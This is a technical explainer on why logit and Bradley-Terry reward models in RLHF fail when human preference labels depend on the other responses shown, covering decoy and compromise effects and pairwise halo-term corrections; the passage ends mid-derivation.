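# When human preference labels depend on the other options shown: failures of the logit reward model and what pairwise interaction terms can correct

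## What reward models assume about a human choice

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number, higher for responses that people tend to prefer. Developers fit it to the choices of annotators, who see several responses to the same prompt and pick the best one or rank them all. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Developers use this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for qualities such as tone and helpfulness that no automatic check can grade.

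To turn choices into numbers, a developer needs a theory of how people choose. Most of the field uses a theory from psychology and economics in which the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on the other responses shown. In practice, the other responses sometimes do influence the choice. The label then reflects those responses as well as the chosen one, and a single number per response cannot represent both.

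### From the labelling screen to the trained policy

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical labelling task. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. One response suggests apologising, giving a reason and naming a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that you were busy. The annotator prefers the first. The responses shown together in one task are the choice set, and the annotator's pick is the label.

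Many choice sets contain more than two responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed annotators four continuations of a text and asked for the best, because this spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses together, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses became 36 comparisons. A dataset of "pairwise" preferences can therefore come from annotators who never saw just two responses at a time.

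Annotators also disagree with one another, so any usable theory of the labels has to be probabilistic. Those who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on only about 60 percent of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25 percent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single score. The input contains the prompt and one response but none of the other options, so a response's score cannot vary with those options, however large the network is.

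In the last step the language model, now called the policy, learns to produce responses with high scores. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\rho$, so the policy $\pi$ maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a closed form, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reads as a Bayesian update of the original model: $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rewards enter through an exponential, and a small $\beta$ magnifies them. Suppose annotators choose response A twice as often as response B, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds of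 producing A rather than B by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A modest error in the odds that annotators appear to give can thus become a large one in what the policy writes.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the multinomial logit

For two responses $i$ and $j$, the Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

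The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and only the difference between the two rewards matters. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ turns the same probability into a share: $e^{r_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r_i}$ and $e^{r_j}$. The multinomial logit extends that share to a choice set $S$ of any size:

$$P(i\mid S) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k\in S} e^{r_k}}.$$

The probability of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For complete rankings, the Plackett-Luce model applies the same formula repeatedly, first to choose the top response from the whole set, then to choose the next from those that remain.

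Fitting means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. In practice developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up, over all labelling tasks, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(S,\,i)} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k\in S} e^{r_k}}.$$

If 75 of 100 annotators choose A over B, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.75$, so the reward gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. A fitted reward gap is only the log-odds of choosing one option over the other. The level of the rewards is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. InstructGPT's developers set the level by shifting the rewards so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

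These formulas are still standard. Lambert, in an edition dated September 2026, writes that most preference tuning uses Bradley-Terry models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method that trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, but its loss still contains the Bradley-Terry formula. *GRAM* (2025), which builds a reward model from a text generator, uses a regularised version of the same loss.

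### Where the formula comes from

The logit follows from three assumptions. Each response has a utility $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The annotator picks the response with the highest utility. The noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

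Response $i$ wins with utility $u$ if its own utility is $u$ and every other utility is lower. The density of the first event is $e^{-(u-r_i)}\exp(-e^{-(u-r_i)})$. The probability of the second is the product of $\exp(-e^{-(u-r_k)})$ over the other responses $k$. When these are multiplied together the exponents add up, and the result is

$$e^{r_i}\,e^{-u}\exp\!\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}\Big).$$

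It remains to integrate over all values of $u$. Substituting $t = e^{-u}$ turns the integral into

$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_i}\exp\!\Big(-t\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}\Big)\,dt = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}},$$

which is the multinomial logit. Heckman (2023), in *Conditional Logit Models*, takes a shorter road, under the name "Weibull" for the same distribution: the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is again Gumbel, so all the rivals of $i$ collapse into a single rival and the problem reduces to two options.

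Researchers interpret the noise differently. Zeng and colleagues treat it as randomness in how one decision maker perceives a reward. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats it as differences in taste between people, each of whom chooses without randomness. Both interpretations assume that $r$ is fixed before the annotator sees the options, an assumption psychologists have long doubted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it.

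The derivation relies most on independence. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* states the full assumption that the disturbances are independent across options as well as across people. This is hard to believe for near-identical options, because an annotator who likes one paraphrase more than the average person does will probably like the other more too.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

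The logit has a property that R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, made the basis of a theory of choice in 1959. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between two options to be the same in every choice set that contains both. For any two such sets $S$ and $T$,

$$\frac{P(i\mid S)}{P(j\mid S)} = \frac{P(i\mid T)}{P(j\mid T)}.$$

That the logit satisfies the condition takes two lines:

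$$\frac{P(i\mid S)}{P(j\mid S)} = \frac{e^{r_i}/\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}}{e^{r_j}/\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k}}$$

$$= e^{r_i-r_j}.$$

In the logit model, the ratio of two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on the other options shown, because the sum over the choice set cancels. If A is chosen three times as often as B when only those two are shown, the model predicts the same ratio when they appear among nine options.

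The logit also follows from IIA, and Heckman's lecture notes derive it from Luce's axioms without assuming Gumbel noise. Take some response $b$ as a benchmark and define $r_i$ as the log-odds of $i$ against $b$ when an annotator sees only those two. If IIA holds and no probability is zero, then in any larger set that includes $b$, the probability of $i$ equals $e^{r_i}$ times the probability of $b$. Since the probabilities must sum to one, this gives the logit. Assuming IIA is therefore equivalent to assuming a logit with one fixed reward per response, where the rewards are defined up to an added constant. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that the Plackett-Luce model is also independent of the choice set in Luce's sense, so collecting rankings and fitting that model does not avoid the assumption.

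IIA is useful because, as Heckman notes, it lets an economist estimate demand for a product that is not yet on sale, using only the product's characteristics and people's choices among existing products. RLHF depends on the same kind of inference, because the policy produces responses that no annotator has seen and the reward model must score each one alone. But economists criticized IIA early on. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, acknowledged that the logit's computational simplicity was attractive but called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

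### Dog, cat and feline

Xu and colleagues show the problem using three one-word messages, each a guess at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, and cat lovers have no preference between "cat" and "feline". Shown "dog" and "cat", people split evenly, so a logit model gives the two messages equal rewards. "Feline" should get the same reward as "cat". When all three are shown, the model therefore gives each a probability of 1/3, although half the population would still choose "dog".

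"Dog" has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although no dog lover has changed their mind. In the population as described, "dog" would keep its half, and the cat lovers would divide theirs into two quarters:

| Choice set | Message | Actual share | Logit with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | dog | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | cat | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| dog, cat, feline | dog | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| | cat | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| | feline | 1/4 | 1/3 |

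The actual odds of "dog" against "cat" move from 1:1 to 2:1 when "feline" is added, and no single set of rewards fits both screens. Rewards that match the three-message screen put "dog" ahead of "cat" by $\log 2$, so they predict that two thirds of people will choose "dog" when only "dog" and "cat" are shown, but the actual share is half. IIA holds within each group and fails only when the two groups are pooled. A cat lover's odds between "cat" and "feline", for example, are even whether or not "dog" is shown.

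Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, and *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) traces it to the economist Gérard Debreu. In the teaching example in Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, car and bus take equally long and each gets half the travellers. If the modeller counts red buses and blue buses as separate options, the predicted car share drops to a third, and each further colour lowers it again.

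Near-duplicates are common in preference data because developers usually draw the responses on a screen from one model, or from a few versions of it. Ziegler and colleagues remark that pairs of similar outputs play a large role in their training for this reason. The size of the resulting error in the learned rewards depends on how the duplicates are distributed across the choice sets. With more than two responses per screen, the reward model can even give the less popular kind of response the higher reward.

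### Arrow's condition, and two kinds of halo

Voting theory has a condition with the same name. The economist Kenneth Arrow applied it to rules that combine the voters' rankings into one group ranking. It requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders A and B, so that order must stay the same if voters change only where they rank a third candidate. The set of candidates is fixed, and the condition involves no probabilities.

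The Borda count breaks Arrow's condition. With three candidates, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. When three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the winner is B, with 7 points to A's 6. If the last two voters move C to the bottom and rank B, A, C, then A has 8 points and B still has 7. The winner changes even though no voter changed their order of A and B.

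A reward model can satisfy Luce's condition even when the procedure that pools its annotators' preferences violates Arrow's. The fitted probabilities of any logit satisfy Luce's condition exactly. But Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when annotators differ in ways the model does not observe, Bradley-Terry fitting amounts to a Borda count over their separate preferences, which violates Arrow's condition. Both Rawat and *AllotNet* (2026) cite this result. Adding or removing responses on the labelling screen tests Luce's condition but not Arrow's.

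One way to relax Luce's condition is to add halo terms to the logit. A halo term is a number added to one option's utility when a particular other option is in the choice set. For example, "dog", "cat" and "feline" could each have a base utility of 0, with "cat" and "feline" each lowering the other's utility by $\log 2$, about 0.69, when both are present. The exponentials on the three-message screen are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Without "feline", the utility of "cat" returns to 0 and "dog" and "cat" have equal shares again, so one set of numbers fits both screens. A halo term can also be positive, if one response makes another look better.

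The word "halo" was in use for customer choice by 2018, when Maragheh, Chronopoulou and Davis wrote *A customer choice model with halo effect*, and *DeepHalo* (2026) carries it over to neural networks. In psychology, the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is an error in rating one person or thing on several traits, where a good general impression raises every rating. An annotator who marks a fluent response as accurate because it reads well is making this error. It can happen with a single response on the screen, where a halo term has no effect because there are no other responses to interact with.

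## Why the other options change a person's choice, and the evidence

The expected sign of a halo term depends on why one response affects the choice of another. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and marketing, where researchers add an option to a choice set and measure how often people then choose the others. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) names three effects as central to this work. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its choices from the options it resembles. In the attraction effect, a new option makes a similar but clearly better option more popular. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when the new one makes it the middle of the range.

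Each of these breaks IIA. The attraction effect can also break a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Any model with fixed rewards and random noise obeys regularity, as Ghaderi notes in *Attention-Entropy Random Utility* (2026). A response with the highest utility among three also has the highest utility in any pair that includes it. Correlated noise can therefore explain why near-duplicates split votes, but no noise distribution can explain why a new option raises another option's share. The utilities have to change with the choice set to explain that, as they do in a halo model.

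### Near-duplicates and mixed populations

The "cat" and "feline" example illustrated the similarity effect. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, mention the common belief in marketing that a firm should make a new product as unlike its existing ones as possible, so that it does not take their sales. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky explained the effect with a theory called elimination by aspects, in which an option wins through the features its rivals lack. A near-copy of an option has almost all the same features, so the two divide the choices that those features attract, while a dissimilar option keeps its own.

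The pet example also pooled people with different tastes, and pooled choices can violate IIA even when no options are near-duplicates. Suppose half the annotators like short answers, half like thorough ones, and each person's choices follow a logit model. Response A is short, B is longer, and C is the longest and includes a worked example.

| Annotators | Exponentials of the rewards of A, B, C | Shares when A and B are shown | Shares when A, B and C are shown |
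|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer short answers | 3, 1, 1 | 75%, 25% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Prefer thorough answers | 1, 3, 6 | 25%, 75% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Everyone | | 50%, 50% | 35%, 25%, 40% |

Within each group, the odds of A against B stay at 3:1 or 1:3, but in the whole population they move from 1:1 to 1.4:1 when C is added. Response C attracts 60 percent of the annotators who like thorough answers but only 20 percent of the others, so the labels that favour A or B now come mainly from people who like short answers. The order can also reverse. If 55 percent of annotators liked thorough answers, B would beat A by 52.5 percent to 47.5 without C, but with C shown, A would get 32.5 percent and B 25.5.

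Both A and B lose share when C is added. This always happens in a mixture of logits, because adding a response lowers each person's probability of choosing every other response, and so lowers the average. Simonson and Tversky make the same point in *Choice in Context* about people who pick what they value most. Differences in taste can change the relative popularity of two options, but they cannot make an option more popular than it was in the smaller set. A rise in share is therefore better evidence of a true context effect than a change in odds, provided choice sets are assigned at random. Otherwise, people with different tastes may see different sets, and this choice-set confounding can look like any of these effects.

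### Decoys

Huber and colleagues tried to produce such a rise. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer cost \$1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost \$2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a \$1.80 beer with a rating of 40. The first beer, called the target, has higher quality than the decoy at the same price. The \$2.60 beer, called the competitor, has higher quality than the decoy but costs more. Researchers call such a decoy asymmetrically dominated because the target is at least as good as the decoy on both attributes, while the competitor is not.

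Only about 2 percent of choices went to the decoys, but adding them raised the targets' share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across all the products. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share went from 44 to 66 percent. The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Ninety-three students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, and the targets' share was 53 percent, compared with 56 percent with decoys. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers. A developer who shows annotators the same responses twice, in different choice sets, would have the same problem.

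The experiment also tested explanations for the decoy's effect. A decoy with a quality rating of 40 stretches the range of ratings on the page from 20 points to 30, so the target's 20-point disadvantage may look smaller. Decoys that stretched the range added 13 percentage points to the target's share, while decoys that added a price between the other two, which might draw attention to price, added only 4. However, stretching the range further, with a decoy rated 30, brought no extra gain, so range cannot be the whole explanation. People may also look for an easy comparison. The target is plainly better than the decoy, but comparing the competitor with either of them requires a trade-off, so someone who wants to save effort may choose the target.

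Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people choose whatever they can best justify. The target is better than the decoy, which gives people a reason to choose it that doesn't depend on taste. To test this, Simonson divided 372 students into two groups, telling one that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain, and promising the other confidentiality. A \$1.90 beer was chosen by 31 percent of students when there was no decoy, 43 percent when its own decoy was present and 19 percent when its competitor's was. On average, the difference between an option's share with its own decoy and its share with its competitor's was 17 points larger among students who expected an evaluation. If the same holds for labelling, asking annotators to write a justification could strengthen decoy effects.

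Simonson also fitted a logit model with an extra term for an option that dominated another one in its set. The term was 1.17, with a further 0.44 for students who expected an evaluation. An extra utility of 1.17 multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 3.2. This term is close to a halo term, but it uses a single number for every case of dominance instead of a separate one for each pair.

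### Compromise and contrast

Simonson himself predicted the compromise effect, again from the idea of justification. Someone who is unsure which attribute matters more can defend the middle option as a blend of both. Options in five product categories gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were in the middle, and the gain was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases. In one category, students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent chance. They also read about a third battery that was not available. When the third battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6 percent risk, 60 percent chose the 14-hour battery. When it lasted 10 hours and had no risk, 66 percent chose the 12-hour one. The odds of choosing the 12-hour battery were thus nearly three times as high in the second case.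 Vote splitting cannot explain this difference, because nobody could choose the third battery.

Expecting to be evaluated made almost no difference to the compromise effect, which weakens the explanation that people choose what they can justify. Simonson and Tversky offer another explanation, extremeness aversion, in which people compare each option with the others shown and give its disadvantages more weight than its advantages. An extreme option has one large disadvantage and the middle option has only small ones, so people favor the middle one.

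Compromise and similarity have opposite effects on the option that becomes the middle. Compromise makes people more likely to choose it, but similarity makes them less likely to, because it is usually also the option nearest to the added one. Simonson placed some of the added options at a distance to keep vote splitting small. For AI responses, the middle might be an answer of moderate length or one with a moderate number of caveats. A very long answer would then help or hurt a fairly long one depending on how close they are, and a developer could not safely fix the sign of a halo term in advance from similarity alone.

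Simonson and Tversky also studied contrast, in which a product looks like better value beside a worse bargain. Sixty people chose between an Emerson microwave oven and a larger Panasonic, both discounted by 35 percent, and 43 percent took the Panasonic. Another sixty could also choose a still larger Panasonic, discounted by only 10 percent. The smaller Panasonic's share rose to 60 percent and the Emerson's fell from 57 to 27 percent. Everyone had examined all the ovens beforehand, so the second group learned nothing about the market from the third option.

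A new option can also make people less willing to choose at all. Ghaderi describes a 1992 experiment by Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which adding a better music player reduced the share of a popular cheap one and increased the number of people who bought neither. A labelling screen with a "tie" or "neither" button also lets labellers decline to choose, and the odds that they press it may depend on the responses shown.

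Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, derive both attraction and compromise from one formula. It comes from research on perception, where neurons appear to encode a quantity relative to others nearby. If $x_n$ is the value of option $x$ on attribute $n$, the value of $x$ in the choice set $X$ is

$$V(x;X)=\sum_{y\in X\setminus x}\;\sum_{n}\frac{x_n}{x_n+y_n}.$$

The person compares $x$ with every other option, one attribute at a time. Suppose two responses are judged on thoroughness and ease of reading, and A scores 8 and 4 while B scores 5 and 6. When only these two are shown, A is worth $8/13 + 4/10 = 1.015$ and B is worth 0.985, so A wins. A third response, C, scores 1 and 5, so it is worse than B on both attributes but easier to read than A. Comparing each with C adds 1.333 to A's value and 1.379 to B's, so B now wins by 2.363 to 2.349. If C scores 1 and 8 instead, B is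 the middle response on both attributes and still beats A, by 2.247 to 2.238.

This formula adds up one contribution from each of the other options, so it has the same form as a sum of halo terms. A logit that used these values as utilities would be a pairwise-interaction logit. Eye-tracking experiments give some support to this pairwise form. According to Landry and Webb, people usually compare options in pairs on a single attribute, and one early study recorded three-way comparisons only about 2 percent as often as two-way ones. If annotators read long responses in the same way, most context effects should be pairwise. But two paragraphs of prose are harder to compare attribute by attribute than two prices, and a dispute over the attraction effect centres on that difference.

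### Do decoys work without numbers?

By 2014 the attraction effect was a textbook finding, but nearly all the experiments described options with small tables of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies to test whether the effect also occurs without such tables. In 27 of them, people could judge at least one attribute without a number, such as by sight, taste or touch, and none of these 27 produced a significant attraction effect. In one, people chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid after tasting them. Adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share of normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, although the drop just missed statistical significance. Frederick and colleagues call a change in this direction a repulsion effect, and they found a significant one only with bottled water.

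Other studies kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one attribute. The gambles showed the chance of winning either as a percentage or as a shaded part of a wheel. The televisions had either a quality rating or a sample image. The last column of the table below is the change in the log-odds of the target against the competitor, calculated from the published counts. In a halo model, this change equals the decoy's halo term for the target minus its halo term for the competitor.

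| Options | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Number | 14% | 28% | +0.87 |
| | Picture | 24% | 26% | +0.12 |
| Gambles, second study | Number | 21% | 37% | +0.77 |
| | Picture | 34% | 35% | +0.03 |
| Televisions | Number | 33% | 57% | +1.00 |
| | Picture | 53% | 35% | −0.73 |

When the options were described with numbers, the decoy had about the same effect as a reward difference of 0.8 to 1. With pictures, the effect on the gambles nearly vanished. The reversal for televisions was probably due to chance, because it disappeared when Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 4,033 web users. The attraction effect with numbers remained in the repeat study.

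Two further results bear on AI responses. Frederick and colleagues reran an older experiment that had described quality with both numbers and words. They found the attraction effect again, but it disappeared when they described quality in words alone. They also asked some people to rate the television images before choosing, and in that group the decoy raised the target's share from 34 to 41 percent, a small but significant increase. A similar exercise with the gambles had no such effect. Making annotators score each response for accuracy and clarity before they choose might therefore create some of the conditions for the attraction effect, but there is little evidence for this.

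A second team reached a similar conclusion in the same year. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 of those attempts gave reliable results, and low statistical power could not explain so many failures. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect substantially smaller.

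Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect weakens if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, cannot easily see that the target dominates the decoy, differ widely in how they weigh the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. Rath et al., who study decoys in visual perception, describe a 2021 experiment by Trendl and colleagues that used films as options, avoided all these problems and found no effect. Rath et al. suggest that the films used as decoys may not have been truly dominated. They also cite experiments in which the effect reversed when the options were arranged in a triangle, so the layout of a labelling screen may also matter.

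Part of the disagreement arises because researchers have used "attraction effect" for two different things, as Castillo points out. One is a rise in the target's share, which violates regularity. The other violates a stricter consistency condition, so Castillo expected it to be more common, and an experiment that measured both found that it was. Even this weaker effect is a problem for a reward model, because a decoy can change the odds between two responses without raising the share of either.

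The experiments give little reason to expect large attraction effects between ordinary AI responses. One response is rarely better than another in every respect, and annotators read prose instead of ratings. The most likely exception is a screen with two samples from the same model, one of which repeats the other's answer but adds an obvious mistake. Even then, the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the flawed copy could make the correct one look better by comparison or make the annotator doubt the answer both give.

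### Violations among randomly chosen options

Decoy experiments show how carefully chosen options can affect choices, but labelling screens usually contain whatever the models generated. In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) compared sets of options designed to affect choices with sets that were not. Participants judged similarity rather than preference. They saw a picture of a food and picked the most similar one from three or four others. All the pictures came from the same collection of 100.

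For one survey, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of questions by hand. The questions in a pair shared a target picture and two options but had different third options. Each of the 207 participants saw one version of every question. In the clearest case, people chose kiwi more often when the third option was a strawberry, and raspberry more often when it was a pear. The added fruit drew choices away from the option of its own colour, as the similarity effect predicts. For the other survey, a computer drew four random options for each of 100 targets, then made four more questions per target by leaving out one option at a time. Each question received about 30 answers on average.

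Corrêa and colleagues fitted a separate logit for each target and measured how far the real answers were from the logit's predictions. A standard goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.000015 for the handmade questions and 0.00002 for the random ones, so both surveys violated IIA. They also ran a Bayesian check that simulated many surveys from the fitted logit. The simulated answers fit as badly as the real ones 4.1 percent of the time for the handmade questions and 0.56 percent of the time for the random ones.

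To measure the size of the violation, the researchers let each option's score vary from question to question by a random amount. The standard deviation of this amount was 0.29 in the handmade survey and about 0.22 in the random survey, while the scores themselves had standard deviations of 2.1 and about 1.6. The ratio is about 0.14 in both surveys. Some variation would appear by chance even if IIA held, but simulated data that obeyed IIA gave only 0.049. With a standard deviation of 0.22 per option, the log-odds between two options typically change by about 0.31 when a question loses one of its other options, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.4. This change is much smaller than the effect of a numerical decoy, but it occurred in choice sets that were not designed to produce it.

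Corrêa and colleagues then tested whether differences between participants could explain the result. For each of the 148 people who had answered four-option questions, they calculated how improbable that person's answers were, given everyone's choices. They compared the gap between the most and least unusual participants with the gap expected in a uniform population. The observed gap was larger than expected (p = 0.03), but removing one outlier raised the p-value to 0.27. They concluded that the population was fairly homogeneous and that the violations probably came from context effects.

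The test supports that conclusion less strongly than it may seem, because it would miss two balanced groups with opposite tastes. If half the people choose A over B with odds of 3:1 and the other half with odds of 1:3, each answer has a pooled probability of one half, so everyone's answers are equally improbable, as they would be in a uniform population. The test also does not estimate how much of the violation could come from differences between people. Corrêa and colleagues note that people can differ more in their preferences than in their judgments of similarity. When IIA fails in preference labels, a mixed population should therefore be one of the first explanations to consider.

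None of these human experiments used AI responses. They show that IIA can fail, and in which directions, but their effect sizes were measured on choices among beers, gambles and pictures of food. A developer who needs the effect size for preference data has to measure it on responses like those in the dataset.

### Language models as judges

Some developers use a language model instead of human annotators to pick the better response. Decoy effects in such a model would change the labels it produces, but would not be evidence about human labels.

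In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. For a nursing job, one candidate, the target, had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and a second had the reverse. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years and five, so it was worse than the target on both counts. Both models strongly favoured certain positions and letters, so they presented the candidates in every possible order and averaged the results. The decoy raised the target's probability of being chosen in all six occupations tested for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Adding a warning about decoys to the prompt did not remove the bias. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.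 Candidates who were worse than both of the others made little difference to either model.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found a less regular pattern in product choices. It measured how much the target's share changed when a decoy was present, separately for cheap and expensive targets. For Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, the share rose by 20 percentage points when the target was the cheap product and fell by 18 when it was the expensive one. Both changes fit a shift towards the cheaper product whenever a third one appears. The results for cheap targets alone would have looked like strong evidence of an attraction effect. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral showed mostly the opposite pattern, as the share rose by 24 points for expensive targets and fell by 3 for cheap ones.

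These models are several generations old and differed from one another, so their numbers are not a reliable guide to a current judge. The method can be reused, and it costs much less to present the same candidates to a language model hundreds of times, in every order and with each option in turn as the target, than to recruit enough annotators for the same experiment. Both studies also described options through a few explicit attributes, the format in which people show the strongest attraction effects, so a judge that compares long answers may behave differently.

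### Influences that are not context effects

Some factors that affect a label don't depend on which other responses are shown, but they can look like context effects in the data.

Position is the best-known reason that other options change a person's choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which shoppers preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. Suppose annotators also favour whichever response is furthest to the right. If a developer always adds a third response at that end, the second loses its advantage, and the odds between the first two change even though nobody reacted to the content of the third. Showing the responses in random order spreads the advantage evenly among them.

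Options shown earlier can also affect a choice. Simonson and Tversky had students choose between personal computers at prices that made extra memory either expensive or cheap. All the students then chose from the same new options. Of those who had seen expensive memory, 52 percent took the computer with more of it, compared with 18 percent of the others. A halo term for the current choice set cannot represent this contrast effect, because the cause lies in a previous set. On a labelling platform, an annotator who has just read ten poor answers may judge the eleventh more generously.

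Fatigue makes labels noisier whatever the options are. If the large choice sets come late in a session, fatigue can be mistaken for an effect of set size, because random answers push the odds towards even in those sets. Mixing small and large sets throughout the session avoids this problem.

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and justify the decision. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants did not report 91 percent of these switches, and many wrote reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. The experiment did not test IIA, because the switch happened after the choice and every choice set had two responses. But it limits the use of written reasons to check for context effects, because those reasons are weak evidence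 of what made annotators choose. An annotator influenced by a third response may sincerely give a reason that doesn't mention it.

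## What a logit reward model learns when the choice set matters

When the odds between two responses change from one choice set to the next, a logit reward model can only fit a compromise between the choice sets in its training data. In work posted in December 2023, Xu and colleagues were the first to work out how this compromise affects a language model. They found that the reward can favour the kind of response that most people like less.

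### How a majority can lose

Their argument uses a simple population, which they call a dichotomy model, with two types of response and two types of person. Each person gives a reward of 1 to every response of one type and 0 to every response of the other. People always choose the type they like if it is shown, and they choose at random between responses of the same type. Suppose type 1 is a short answer, type 2 is a long one, and 60 percent of annotators prefer short answers.

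If annotators see one answer of each type, the short one wins 60 to 40, and the logit gives it a reward lead of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Now suppose they see two short answers and one long one. The people who like short answers divide between the two, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the observed ones, which requires

$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} = \ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.29.$$

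The long answer now has the higher reward, although no annotator has changed their mind. The model therefore predicts that a long answer would beat a short one 57 percent of the time, but the true figure is 40 percent. More labels from the same kind of choice set would not help, because the model already fits those sets perfectly.

Training the policy magnifies the error. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards learned from three-answer sets multiply the odds of a long answer over a short one by $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 18, while the rewards learned from pairs multiply the odds of a short answer over a long one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The same annotators would produce very different language models depending on how many answers they saw at a time. Halo terms between answers of the same type could represent the split, as they did for "cat" and "feline".

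The result also depends on how a developer turns choices into pairs. If annotators rank all three answers, the 60% who prefer short answers put both of them above the long one, and the other 40% put the long one first. Splitting these rankings into all their pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, leaves short answers ahead of long ones by 60 to 40. But if annotators name only their favourite, the developer may record a win for it over each of the other two. Each annotator who picks the long answer then contributes two wins over short answers, while each who picks a short answer contributes only one win over the long one. For every 100 annotators, long answers get 80 of these wins and short answers get 60. The ratio is again 4 to 3, so the reversal remains.

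### The threshold for a reversal

Real choice sets vary in composition. Suppose each set contains $K$ responses, each of which has an independent probability $z$ of being type 1, and let $p$ be the share of people who prefer type 1. Sets with only one type contain no information about the reward gap between the types. In the mixed sets, type 1 receives a share $p$ of the choices. Xu and colleagues show that the logit gives type 1 the lower reward whenever $p$ is below

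$$F(z) = \frac{z - z^K}{1 - z^K - (1-z)^K}.$$

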